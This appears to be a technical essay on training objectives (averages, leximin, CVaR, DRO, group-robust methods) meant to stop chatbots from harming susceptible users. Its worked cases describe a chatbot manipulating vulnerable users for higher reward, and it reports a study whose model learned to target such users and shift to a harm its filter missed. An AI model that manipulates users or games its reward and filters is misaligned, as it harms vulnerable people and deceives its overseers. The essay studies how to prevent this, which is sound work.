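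Benefits to other users increase the harm that an average allows. If the update in Case B also helped each of the 980 by 0.01, average harm would drop to 0.0002. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in averages over prompts and call it "safety compensation". In their example, a response is unsafe if its cost is above zero. One response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5 and the model passes. They also fine-tuned a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, but their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

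That method replaces each cost *c* with max(*c*, 0), so a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. As the penalty weight grows without limit, the rectified penalty becomes a ban on unsafe responses. Applying the same rectification to users in Case A changes average harm from −0.0096 to 0.01, which at least makes the loss visible. In Case B it changes nothing because no user's harm is negative, and a budget of 0.01 still allows the manipulation.

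*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer replacements for the average constraint. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee of safety, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost. Neither protects users individually. Comparing distributions of levels instead of effects can also hide an individual's loss, as it did for Ben.

### The most harmed user and the next

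A per-user worst-case objective ignores everyone except the person who fares worst:

minimise max over *i* of *h*ᵢ.

This quantity, like the other measures below, can be the whole objective or can replace average harm in a penalty or a budget. In Case A it is 0.5 under the new behaviour and 0 under the old one, so the developer keeps the old one. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) uses the same idea to judge search engines and recommender systems. It links the usual averages to average utilitarianism and the worst case to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off person does under it.

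A pure maximum ignores everyone but the worst-off user. Suppose losses are measured against not using the chatbot at all, and one user loses 0.5 from any version of it because it keeps her up at night. The maximum loss is then 0.5 whether the chatbot harms nobody else or also manipulates 19 other people who lose 0.5 each, so the objective gives the developer no reason to prefer the less harmful chatbot. Measuring regret would break this tie, since no policy could have done better for her and her regret is therefore zero. It wouldn't help if the worst user's regret were the same under both policies.

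Ties of this kind are common in practice. Diaz and colleagues simulated pairs of rankings and found that a worst-case score often gave both the same value. Many systems return only the top of a ranking, and the score counts any relevant item they omit as ranked last, so the worst-off user does equally badly under both rankings.

They fix this with the *leximin* rule, which they trace to the economist Amartya Sen. It compares the worst-off people under two options and, if they do equally well, compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, until the scores differ. In one of their examples, both options have a lowest score of 0.01 and a next lowest of 0.04. The third-lowest scores are 0.12 and 0.07, so the rule selects the option with 0.12. In the case of the sleepless user, leximin selects the chatbot that spares the other 19.

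*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines the rule for training, using groups instead of individuals. Training first finds all the models that give the worst-off group the best possible result, then keeps the ones that do best for the second-worst group, and so on. The paper measures each group's relative improvement, but notes that the same procedure can refine other fairness criteria.

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, which is a problem for leximin. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is inherently sensitive to approximation error, and they choose their definitions to avoid this instability. Suppose one policy harms its worst-off user by 0.500 and nineteen others by 0.49, while another harms its worst-off user by 0.501 and nobody else. Strict leximin picks the first because its worst-case harm is 0.001 lower, a difference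 no harm measure could reliably detect. Treating worst-case harms within some tolerance of each other, say 0.02, as equal would help, but someone has to choose the tolerance.

### The worst few per cent

CVaR protects more than one person without ranking everybody. Rewritten for harms, where the bad tail is the upper one, its threshold formula becomes

CVaR(*h*) = min over η of { η + (1/(α*n*)) Σ max(*h*ᵢ − η, 0) }.

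In Case A at α = 10%, the best cut-off η is −0.02. The 980 users who gain are exactly at the cut-off and add nothing, while the 20 who lose each exceed it by 0.52, for a total of 10.4. Dividing by α*n* = 100 gives 0.104, and adding the cut-off gives 0.084. The worst-affected 100 users are the 20 who lose 0.5 and 80 of those who gain 0.02, so calculating their mean harm directly gives the same result, (10 − 1.6)/100 = 0.084.

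The same number is the result of a worst-case reweighting:

CVaR(*h*) = max over *q* of Σ *q*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where Σ *q*ᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ *q*ᵢ ≤ 1/(α*n*).

An ordinary average gives each user a weight of 1/*n*. CVaR allows any reweighting that gives no user more than 1/α times that weight, which is 50 times at α = 2%. The worst case puts the maximum weight on the worst-affected 2% and none on anyone else. This is the worst-subpopulation average that Jeong and Namkoong use for treatment effects. A developer therefore has to choose how small a group to protect, but doesn't need to know in advance which users are susceptible.

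The objective is the ordinary average at level α = 1 and becomes the worst case as α approaches zero, as Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*. They also show that a smaller α makes learning slower. For a learner that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown pay-offs, the unavoidable total shortfall grows in proportion to 1/√α, so it is about seven times as large at α = 0.02 as at α = 1.

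In Case B, applying the budget of 0.01 to CVaR at 2% instead of to the average stops the manipulation, because the mean harm among the worst 2% is 0.5. A *penalty* on CVaR is less dependable. With 20 susceptible users, manipulation raises average reward by 0.006 and CVaR by 0.5, so a weight of only 0.012 is enough to deter it. But suppose the developer sets the weight at 0.1, and 500 users turn out to be susceptible. Manipulating 20 of them adds a penalty of 0.05 and raises average reward by only 0.006. Manipulating all 500 raises average reward by 0.15, which exceeds the penalty. The penalty is still 0.05 because CVaR covers only the 20 worst-harmed users, and harming others no more severely doesn't increase it. A weight above 0.6 would prevent this, as it does for the average penalty, and so would a cap.

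CVaR also takes an ordinary average within the tail, so it treats 20 users who each lose 0.5 the same as 10 who lose 1 and 10 who lose nothing. If a group is much smaller than α, harm to its members may barely raise CVaR. In a service with a million users, capping CVaR at 0.01 with α = 2% would allow the chatbot to manipulate 400 people, each with a loss of 0.5.

### Groups

In a formula, the group-robust objective is to

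minimise max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ *h*ᵢ, summing over the *n*_g members of *g*.

Whether a group-robust objective helps depends on how closely the groups match susceptibility. Suppose a developer uses two age groups of 500, with 15 susceptible users in one and 5 in the other. In Case A, average welfare rises by 0.0044 in the first group and 0.0148 in the second. Because both groups gain on average, the objective selects the behaviour that harms the 20 susceptible users. A group's average falls only if more than one in 26 of its members (about 3.8%) is susceptible, and the first group, which has the higher share, is at 3%.

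The following table applies the objectives to both cases. Its figures are changes in welfare, so a negative number is a harm.

| Objective | Users who count | Mean change, Case A | Mean change, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All 1,000 | +0.0096 | −0.01 |
| Group maximum | The age group with 15 susceptible users | +0.0044 | −0.015 |
| CVaR at 52% | The worst-affected 520 | 0 | −0.019 |
| CVaR at 10% | The worst-affected 100 | −0.084 | −0.1 |
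| CVaR at 2% | The worst-affected 20 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Per-user worst case | One of the 20 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In Case A, CVaR is positive only when α is above 52%, so a developer could reject the change without choosing α precisely. The group-robust objective has no such margin for error. In Case B, capping the worst group's average harm at 0.01 stops the manipulation only because the susceptible users are unevenly spread across the age groups. With 10 in each group, both groups would average exactly 0.01 and the manipulation would pass.

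### Wider uncertainty sets

CVaR and the group maximum are both forms of DRO, which minimises

max over *q* in the uncertainty set of Σ *q*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

For CVaR, the uncertainty set limits each person's weight. For the group maximum, it contains the ordinary average within each listed group. A developer can instead limit how far the whole set of weights departs from equality. Two common measures of that distance are the chi-square divergence,

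(1/(2*n*)) Σ (*nq*ᵢ − 1)²,

and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ *q*ᵢ log(*nq*ᵢ).

In both cases the uncertainty set contains every reweighting whose distance is at most a chosen radius ρ. Searching over all those weights directly would be awkward, but each worst case has an equivalent form with one unknown number. For chi-square, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, set out, it is

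min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √((1/*n*) Σ max(*h*ᵢ − η, 0)²) }.

For KL it is

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log((1/*n*) Σ exp(*h*ᵢ/λ)) }.

In practice, these objectives differ in how a user's weight rises with harm. CVaR gives everyone beyond the cut-off the same weight. Under chi-square, weight grows in proportion to the harm above the cut-off. Under KL, it grows exponentially with harm and never falls quite to zero. Chi-square can therefore distinguish the two tails that have the same CVaR at 2%. At a radius of 24.5, the chi-square objective is 0.5 when 20 users each lose 0.5, and about 0.71 when 10 users each lose 1.

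That sensitivity also gives individual users a lot of influence. At the same radius, chi-square can place 22% of the total weight on one user out of 1,000, while CVaR at 2% can place at most 5%, so an error in that user's harm score matters more under chi-square.

The radius ρ is much harder to interpret than α. Zhai and colleagues show that when ρ is small, the chi-square objective equals average harm plus √(2ρ × the variance of harm), so it penalises unequal effects. In Case A the variance is about 0.0053, and any radius above 0.0087 is enough to reject the new behaviour, but a developer could not tell from that value which users it protects.

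Zhai and colleagues do connect the radius to group size. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, then

mean harm in the worst group ≤ CVaR at level α ≤ chi-square risk at radius ½(1/α − 1)².

The first inequality holds because averaging over a group multiplies its members' weights by one over the group's share. That factor is at most 1/α, so CVaR already allows this reweighting. The second holds because every reweighting CVaR allows lies within that chi-square radius. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

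With the two age groups in Case A, α is 50% and the radius is 0.5. The mean harm in the worse group is −0.0044, CVaR is 0.0008 and the chi-square risk is 0.0632, so the change is acceptable only under the group maximum. The converse of the guarantee doesn't hold, so a good result for every listed group does not guarantee a good result for the worst-affected 2%.

For a 2% group, the radius in this guarantee is ½ × 49² = 1200.5, which is extremely loose. Putting all the weight on one user out of 1,000 gives a divergence of only 499.5, so at this radius the chi-square objective is the same as the per-user worst case for the population in Case A. In a larger population, this radius would allow all the weight to go to any group of about one person in 2,400.

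A much smaller radius would give the same guarantee. Since *nq*ᵢ is at most 1/α for every reweighting that CVaR allows, the average of (*nq*ᵢ)² is also at most 1/α, and the chi-square divergence is at most ½(1/α − 1). When α is 2%, this bound is 24.5, one forty-ninth of the published radius. The corresponding KL radius is log(1/α), or about 3.9. Even with these smaller radii, chi-square and KL give a developer who wants to protect the worst-affected 2% little that CVaR at 2% doesn't, except extra weight on the most severe harms.

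### A tail of users or a tail of responses

Much of the work that applies CVaR to language models protects against something else. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, build on an earlier risk-averse form of RLHF. For each prompt *x*, it considers all the responses that the model might give, takes the average score of the worst share α, and then averages the result over prompts:

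maximise E over *x* of CVaR(*G*(*x*, *Y*)).

*Y* is a random response, and *G* is its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Low scores are bad, so the relevant tail is the lower one. The aim is to prevent a model that usually answers safely from occasionally producing something terrible. Protecting susceptible users requires a tail over people rather than this tail over responses.

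The two can rank systems in opposite order. Suppose every user has many conversations. In an *erratic* system, each reply to any user has a 2% chance of causing a harm of 0.5. In a *targeting* system, as in Case B, the 20 susceptible users always receive harmful replies and other users never do. For simplicity, assume that a user's harm is the average over the replies they receive, and that each prompt reveals who is asking.

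| System | Average harm | Worst 2% of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | Worst 2% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Targeting | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The targeting system would score better under an objective that takes the worst 2% of possible responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. The harm in its replies to a susceptible user doesn't vary by chance, so the worst 2% are as harmful as the rest, and averaging over prompts dilutes that harm. Pooling all conversations and taking the worst 2% doesn't distinguish the two systems, because both get 0.5.

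Pooling also gives more weight to people who use the chatbot more. If each susceptible user has ten conversations and everyone else has one, there are 1,180 conversations, and the worst 2% is about 24. Three susceptible users could account for all 24, leaving the other 17 with no influence on training. Scoring each user before selecting the worst 2% avoids this.

The developer also has to choose how to score each user. Averaging over conversations suits harms that build up, such as growing dependence, but a single reply that persuades someone to relapse can be serious even if the next 99 are excellent. A developer could score each user by their most harmful conversations, then focus the objective on the 2% of users with the worst scores. This guards against both kinds of failure, but it requires enough conversations per user to estimate how harmful their worst few are.

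Some methods mix the tail across users with the tail from chance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) simulated a personalised advertising system and limited the tail risk of low total clicks over a user's series of visits. A low total might mean that the system serves this kind of user badly, or only that the user happened to click little. The constrained policies got fewer clicks on average than the ordinary ones, but more in the worst tail. However, clicks are measured reward, and a system can manipulate users into clicking.

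Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining. This seems unhelpful for protecting susceptible users, because someone looking for permission to drink could choose the least cautious setting.

### When the objective makes a difference

If a policy could respond to each user independently, most of these choices would matter much less. Reducing one user's harm would never increase another's, so a single policy could minimise everyone's harm at once. That policy would be optimal under the average, CVaR at any level, any grouping and the per-user worst case. The same holds when the objective includes reward, provided the penalty is large enough. The penalised average splits into a separate problem for each user, as in Case B, so there are no trade-offs between users for a worst-case objective to prevent.

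"Large enough" has to hold for each person. If manipulating some other user raised reward by 0.3 and caused only 0.1 in harm, the threshold for that user would be 3. The argument also holds only if the harm measure registers the manipulation.

The objectives lead to different policies when the treatment of one user affects the treatment of another. A pooled budget creates this dependence directly, because sparing one user leaves more of the allowance for others. An average budget therefore fails in Case B, where a fixed penalty succeeds, even though the policy can tell every user apart.

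Shared parameters also link users. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) trains a recommender system to minimise CVaR over users. This gives a true tail over people, but they are users whose preferences the system predicts badly, not users it harms. The model gives each user and each item a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together to predict a preference. When the items' numbers are fixed, the best numbers for one user don't depend on anyone else's data, and giving that user more weight only changes how much their data counts relative to a term that keeps the numbers small. But all users share the items' numbers, so when those are trained, the weights determine whose tastes shape the system. A language model shares nearly all its parameters between users, so it has to learn to separate them. It learns this imperfectly, as shown by the harm to ordinary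 users in one of the runs by Williams and colleagues.

A policy also can't treat users separately when it can't tell them apart. Diaz and colleagues give the example of two people who search for "salsa", one wanting a recipe and the other a dance. Any single ranking has to put one of them first. Case A has the same structure if 1,000 people send the same opening message and 20 are susceptible. The developer has to choose one reply for all of them, and optimizing the average leads to the opposite choice from optimizing CVaR at 2%.

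The conflict may not last long, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained could often identify susceptible users by the second turn. A policy could begin with a question and adapt its next reply to the answer. This need not reduce reward much, since such questions scored well in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues. The choice of objective therefore matters most for opening replies, default personalities and users whose messages reveal little about them.

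## Defining the groups, or doing without them

A group-robust objective requires the developer to decide which users belong to which group, while an objective such as CVaR needs no groups. The choice between them determines what the developer must know about users, and which users are left unprotected if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete.

### Demographic groups

Research on fairness in machine learning usually starts with groups defined by traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, but developers often lack even this information. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* attributes the gaps to privacy rules and people's reluctance to disclose such details. Some developers instead use proxies such as location or behaviour, but these put some people in the wrong group.

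Even perfect demographic labels would miss many susceptible users. People of any age can depend on a chatbot or look for permission to drink, and in the earlier age-group example, both groups gained on average while 20 people lost. Demographic groups are also easy to abuse, because whoever defines them can choose ones that make a system look safe. In a large service, for example, grouping users by odd or even birth dates would spread the harmed users almost evenly, so neither group would look worse than the population.

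### Declared and clinical vulnerability

A developer could instead group people by conditions that make them easier to harm, such as addiction or psychosis. This requires health information from users or their clinicians, and it misses people who have no diagnosis or don't want to disclose one, such as someone playing down a drinking problem. A fraudster could also use the resulting list to find people who are especially easy to exploit.

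A diagnosis is only part of what makes a conversation risky, as Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found with a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents. An intent is what the user wants from the conversation:

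- confirmation of a belief
- reassurance that lets the user avoid something
- closeness to the chatbot
- agreement that symptoms are not serious
- permission for, or help with, a risky action
- admiration for an extreme mental state.

A language model played each of the 30 resulting users in conversations with nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Each user talked to each chatbot three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored from 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

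Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbots behaved worst when the user's intent was closeness, risky action or admiration for extreme states, and best when it was reassurance. They generally behaved better with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not when those users sought closeness or help with a risky plan. The published test statistics imply that vulnerability alone accounts for about 47% of the variation among the 30 profiles, intent alone for 15%, and the particular pairing of the two for the remaining 38%. Grouping users by diagnosis alone would therefore average over more than half of this variation and hide the worst harm.

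Intent was not enough by itself either. Simulated healthy adults with the same six intents drew significantly less concerning behaviour.

Risk also generally rose from turn to turn within a conversation, most steeply for mania and psychosis. In one experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply to score at least 7 in a conversation, rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning, although the simulated person's diagnosis was the same. A fixed label for each person can't reflect these changes, so a developer may need to group conversations, or even moments within them, as well as people.

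The user profiles treated worst also differed between chatbots, so a developer can't simply borrow a list of high-risk groups from a study of another developer's system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were broadly concerning, and GPT-5 and the two Gemini models varied more with the user. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

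The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, so the scores don't show how often real users meet such behaviour. The scoring was reasonably reliable, since individual clinicians' ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. SIM-VAIL did not vary age, sex or ethnicity, so its results don't measure how much demographics matter, but they show that risk varies a great deal for reasons that a demographic label doesn't record.

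### Two legal definitions

European law already contains definitions of vulnerable people that a developer might reuse. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It protects individuals as well as groups, so a developer could not defend a system by showing good average results for a group. But the ban covers only those three causes of vulnerability, and it is unclear how far they include a user who is merely lonely or trusts the chatbot too much.

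Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes closer to "gullible", because it names credulity alongside age and mental or physical infirmity. It applies to practices likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to them, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. Courts judge such a practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Under the Directive's recitals, the average-consumer test is not statistical, so this is not literally a group mean. But a training objective that copied it as a mean would dilute harm to a minority of the group. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 200 users who had mentioned addiction were victims, so the typical member of the group came to no harm.

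Neither article gives developers a way to recognise these people in a conversation, and the Directive's focus on economic behaviour leaves out much of what a chatbot can influence.

### Groups inferred from conversation

A developer with access to users' conversations can infer groups from them, without users having to declare anything. One approach is to cluster users by what they like. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts users of dialogue systems into majority and minority clusters and trains a reference model for each, so that further training better reflects the minority's preferences. This is a sensible way to predict satisfaction, but it could backfire for susceptible users. People who enjoy having a bad habit approved of may form their own cluster, and a model trained to satisfy them would approve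 of the habit more.

Other methods look for hidden groups that a model serves badly. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns such groups while reducing the error of the worst one, but it audits the result on different groups. A developer could therefore protect the learned groups well and still fail the people they meant to protect. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a classifier to assign people to groups and proves a limit on how much performance is lost compared with using the true groups. The limit depends on how much the data in the two sets of groups differ. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) also warns that errors in estimating hidden groups may limit the protection of the real ones. All three papers concern prediction, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

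The errors matter most when susceptible users are rare. Suppose a detector flags 18 of the 20 susceptible users in Case B and 5% of the other 980. It flags 67 people, 49 of whom are not susceptible. If the chatbot manipulates all 20 susceptible users, mean harm is 0.134 among flagged users and 0.001 among the rest. Capping mean harm at 0.01 in each group would stop nearly all the manipulation of flagged users, but the chatbot could still manipulate the two susceptible users the detector missed. In a service with a million users and the same proportions, that would be 2,000 people.

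Training may also make the detector less accurate, because a policy trained against it could learn to avoid questions whose answers would reveal that a user is susceptible. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot adapted in a similar way, moving to a kind of harm that the filter let through.

### Overlapping groups

Checking one attribute at a time can miss harm to people with a particular combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

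Something similar could happen in Case B. The 1,000 users could be divided by age and by whether they live alone, with 250 in each of the four combinations. If 10 of the 20 victims are young and live alone, and the other 10 are older and live with someone, then young users, older users, those who live alone and those who don't all have a mean harm of exactly 0.01. But the mean is 0.02 in the two combinations that contain the victims. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations.

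Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, more than there are users in the example. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a simple rule that predicts an outcome better than chance. No efficient method is likely to work in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often work well in practice. They therefore set up a game in which an auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. In a test on crime data, they considered every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes could define.

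Subgroup fairness methods aim to equalise rates across groups, which may not reduce the worst group's harm, since a system can close a gap by treating the better-served group worse. They also cover only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, because if every subgroup counted, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has no such restriction, so it also protects people whom no simple rule describes, but it is more sensitive to mistakes in individual harm scores.

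Overlapping groups create a further difficulty for personalised chatbots, because a user may belong to three groups that prefer different replies but can receive only one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, handle this by keeping separate response probabilities for each group. The system mixes the probabilities for all the user's groups and draws a reply from the mixture. After the user compares two replies, the system updates the probabilities for each of those groups. The goal is for the resulting policy to compete, in every group at once, with the best single set of probabilities for that group.

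They measure success by *distortion*, the average benefit under a group's best fixed choice divided by the average benefit it actually receives. In a test with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and six overlapping groups, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that treats everyone alike. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, which was also better than the standard method.

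The number of groups has little effect on how much data the method needs, but smaller groups require more data. The leading term of a group's error bound is proportional to one over the square root of its share of the population, so for a 2% group this term is about seven times as large as for the whole population with the same number of comparisons.

### Protection without group labels

The idea of protecting unknown groups with DRO goes back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their concern was that a service could gradually drive away the people it serves badly. A speech recogniser that struggles with an accent frustrates its speakers, some of them leave, and the next version trains on fewer examples of their speech. If λ_k is the expected number of users from group *k*, the next round has

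λ_k · ν(*R*_k) + *b*_k

users from that group. *R*_k is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and *b*_k is the number of new arrivals. Since ν falls as the loss rises, a small disadvantage can grow. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and training for the average had almost eliminated one of them from the data after 500 rounds.

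The remedy is to minimise the chi-square objective in each round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove the same guarantee as Zhai and colleagues for every group with at least a share α of users. Their radius, (1/α − 1)², is twice as large only because they don't halve the divergence. If the worst-case loss also stays low enough to keep people using the service, no group falls below α, and the guarantee carries over to the next round. In the simulation, this objective kept accuracy at about 80%.

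They also tested the robust objective on an autocomplete system. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. The researchers recruited people online and assigned each of them to one of the dialects. Participants retyped ten tweets in that dialect with the help of one of ten systems, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the user base would change in the long run. For African-American English, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

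Manipulation changes retention, because a manipulated user may be more likely to stay. The following calculation applies Hashimoto and colleagues' equation to Case B, and its result is an inference, not an experimental finding. Suppose 8 susceptible users and 392 others join each month, and the share of each group that returns equals that group's measured reward. The number of other users settles at 980.

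| Treatment of susceptible users | Share who return | Their number in the long run | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice, rated 0.6 | 60% | 20 | 2% |
| Honest advice they dislike, rated 0.4 | 40% | 13 | 1.3% |
| Manipulation, rated 0.9 | 90% | 80 | 7.5% |

Manipulation quadruples the number of susceptible users, which adds training data from the people it works on. Average harm rises from 0.01 to 0.038, so an alarm set at 0.02 would eventually go off, but only after many more people had been harmed. CVaR at 2% would cover only about 21 of the 80 victims. If susceptible users dislike honest advice, giving it reduces their share below 2%, and a developer who set α to their original share would be protecting a group larger than the one that remains.

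In the speech example, the same loss identifies the badly served users and drives them away. With manipulation, measured reward influences who stays, but the developer can identify the victims only through the harm measure. Even that measure misses people who leave because of the harm, such as someone who relapses and stops using the chatbot, unless the developer follows up with them.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, also do without group labels, but their method protects only people whom a model can identify from the data. They train a second model, the adversary, to predict where the main model makes large errors, using each person's recorded features and correct label. They then give those examples more weight when training the main model, and repeat the two steps. The adversary can't single out one person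 for whom the main model happens to do badly unless the features distinguish that person from others.

Lahoti and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On census data about income, their adversarial method scored 0.881 for the worst-off group, compared with 0.867 for ordinary training. Hashimoto and colleagues' method scored 0.843 or 0.869, depending on how it was tuned. On data about criminal reoffending, the adversarial method did slightly worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.658 against 0.674. Lahoti and colleagues point to unreliable labels and to groups that were hard to predict from the other features. A simple model guessed race with 61% accuracy on the reoffending data, compared with 90% on the income data.

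Their method may suit targeted manipulation well. A chatbot that manipulates only some users must distinguish them by something in the conversation or profile, so an adversary with the same information and enough capacity could in principle find them too. This reasoning doesn't apply to Case A, where the chatbot behaves the same way with everyone and the messages may not reveal who is being harmed. CVaR can still count those users if the developer measures their harm individually. In either case, the adversary has to predict harm rather than measured reward.

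### Who should see the label

A label marking susceptible users could help a chatbot treat them carefully, but it could equally help it identify whom to manipulate. The outcome depends on whether the chatbot receives the label and on which behavior its training rewards.

Brodkey and colleagues give the policy each user's group label both in training and in use, and they show the benefit with a simple example. There are two possible replies and two equally common types of user, and each type values a different reply at 1 and the other at 0. A policy without the label can average at most ½, while a policy with it can give all users their preferred reply and average 1. A label would allow the same kind of tailoring in Case A.

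However, Brodkey and colleagues measure benefit by users' preferences. They prove that when nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply, their method gives the group nearly the full benefit of that reply, provided there are enough data and the limits on the policy allow it. If the label marks people who most want to hear that one drink won't hurt, and their comparisons reflect that wish, we can infer from the theorem that the method would learn to tell them so. Better personalisation makes this problem worse when the objective counts only what users prefer.

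The alternative is to use the label only in the loss, where it determines how heavily a conversation counts during training, and never give it to the model as an input. The model then has to learn from the conversation itself when care is needed, so what it learns can extend to unlabelled people who write in similar ways. If the label is an input, the easiest rule to learn may be to take care only when the label is present, which would leave anyone the developer failed to identify unprotected. The manipulation studies by Williams and colleagues and by Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare these two arrangements, so the advantage of loss-only labels is still inferred rather than measured.

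Williams and colleagues' favourite-colour experiment showed that a model can infer who is susceptible even when the label is left out of its input. A developer might try to remove such information from the model's internal representations, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) cites evidence that most well-known methods for removing demographic information fail. It also warns that successful removal can discard information the task requires. For a chatbot, that could include the fact that a user is three days sober, which a careful reply must take into account.

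Labels used only to compute the loss still require someone to hold the sensitive data. Lahoti and colleagues describe earlier proposals in which a trusted third party stores the data and the developer trains on it in encrypted form. This would reduce the risk of the developer misusing a list of its most vulnerable users, but it wouldn't help vulnerable users who are missing from the list.

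## Training a model on a worst-case objective

Training on user feedback runs in repeated rounds of conversations, scores and updates. A worst-case objective keeps this cycle but changes how much weight each conversation gets in the update. A policy that stops harming one set of users may start harming another, so the developer can't fix these weights in advance and training has to adjust them as it goes.

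### CVaR over users

With a CVaR objective, training has to keep track of the worst-affected few per cent while the policy changes. A 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues ranks the outcomes in each batch and trains on the worst of them. Liu and colleagues instead learn the threshold that separates the tail from the rest, adjusting it alongside the policy. Both methods look at the different responses a model might give to one prompt. Adapted to users, the learned-threshold version would work like this:

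1. Sample a batch of users and run several conversations with each under the current policy. If the users are simulated, run the same users through the honest baseline as well.
2. Estimate each user's harm *h*ᵢ by averaging over that user's conversations and comparing the result with the baseline.
3. Compare each *h*ᵢ with a threshold η carried over from the previous round. Raise η if more than a share α of users exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.
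4. Give each user above the threshold a weight of 1/α, and everyone else a weight of zero.
5. Update the policy so that harmful replies to the weighted users become less likely, while average reward still counts for everybody.
6. Repeat with a new batch.

If *k* of the *m* users in a batch exceed the threshold, step 3 changes it by

η ← η + *s* · (*k*/(α*m*) − 1),

where *s* is the step size. At α = 2%, a batch of 64 should contain 1.28 users above the threshold on average. If it contains three, η rises by 1.34*s*, and if it contains none, η falls by *s*.

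Running several conversations with each user makes it less likely that one unlucky exchange puts someone in the tail. It also allows the update to use comparisons between a user's conversations. But if the policy gives a susceptible user the same harmful advice in all eight of her conversations, comparing them doesn't reveal a better reply, which is the limitation of GRPO that Eshuijs and colleagues pointed out. Conversations under the honest baseline could supply examples of better replies, but running them doubles the total to 1,024 conversations per update, for 64 users with eight conversations under each of two policies.

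### Group-robust training

Group-robust training replaces the threshold with one weight per group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, describe it as a game in which one player sets the weights to make the loss as large as possible and the other adjusts the model to make it small. With harm in place of their loss, the steps are:

1. Start with a weight for each group, for example equal weights that sum to one.
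2. Sample conversations from the groups and estimate each group's mean harm, *H*_g.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(*s* · *H*_g), then divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to one again.
4. Update the policy to reduce the weighted sum of the groups' harms.
5. Repeat.

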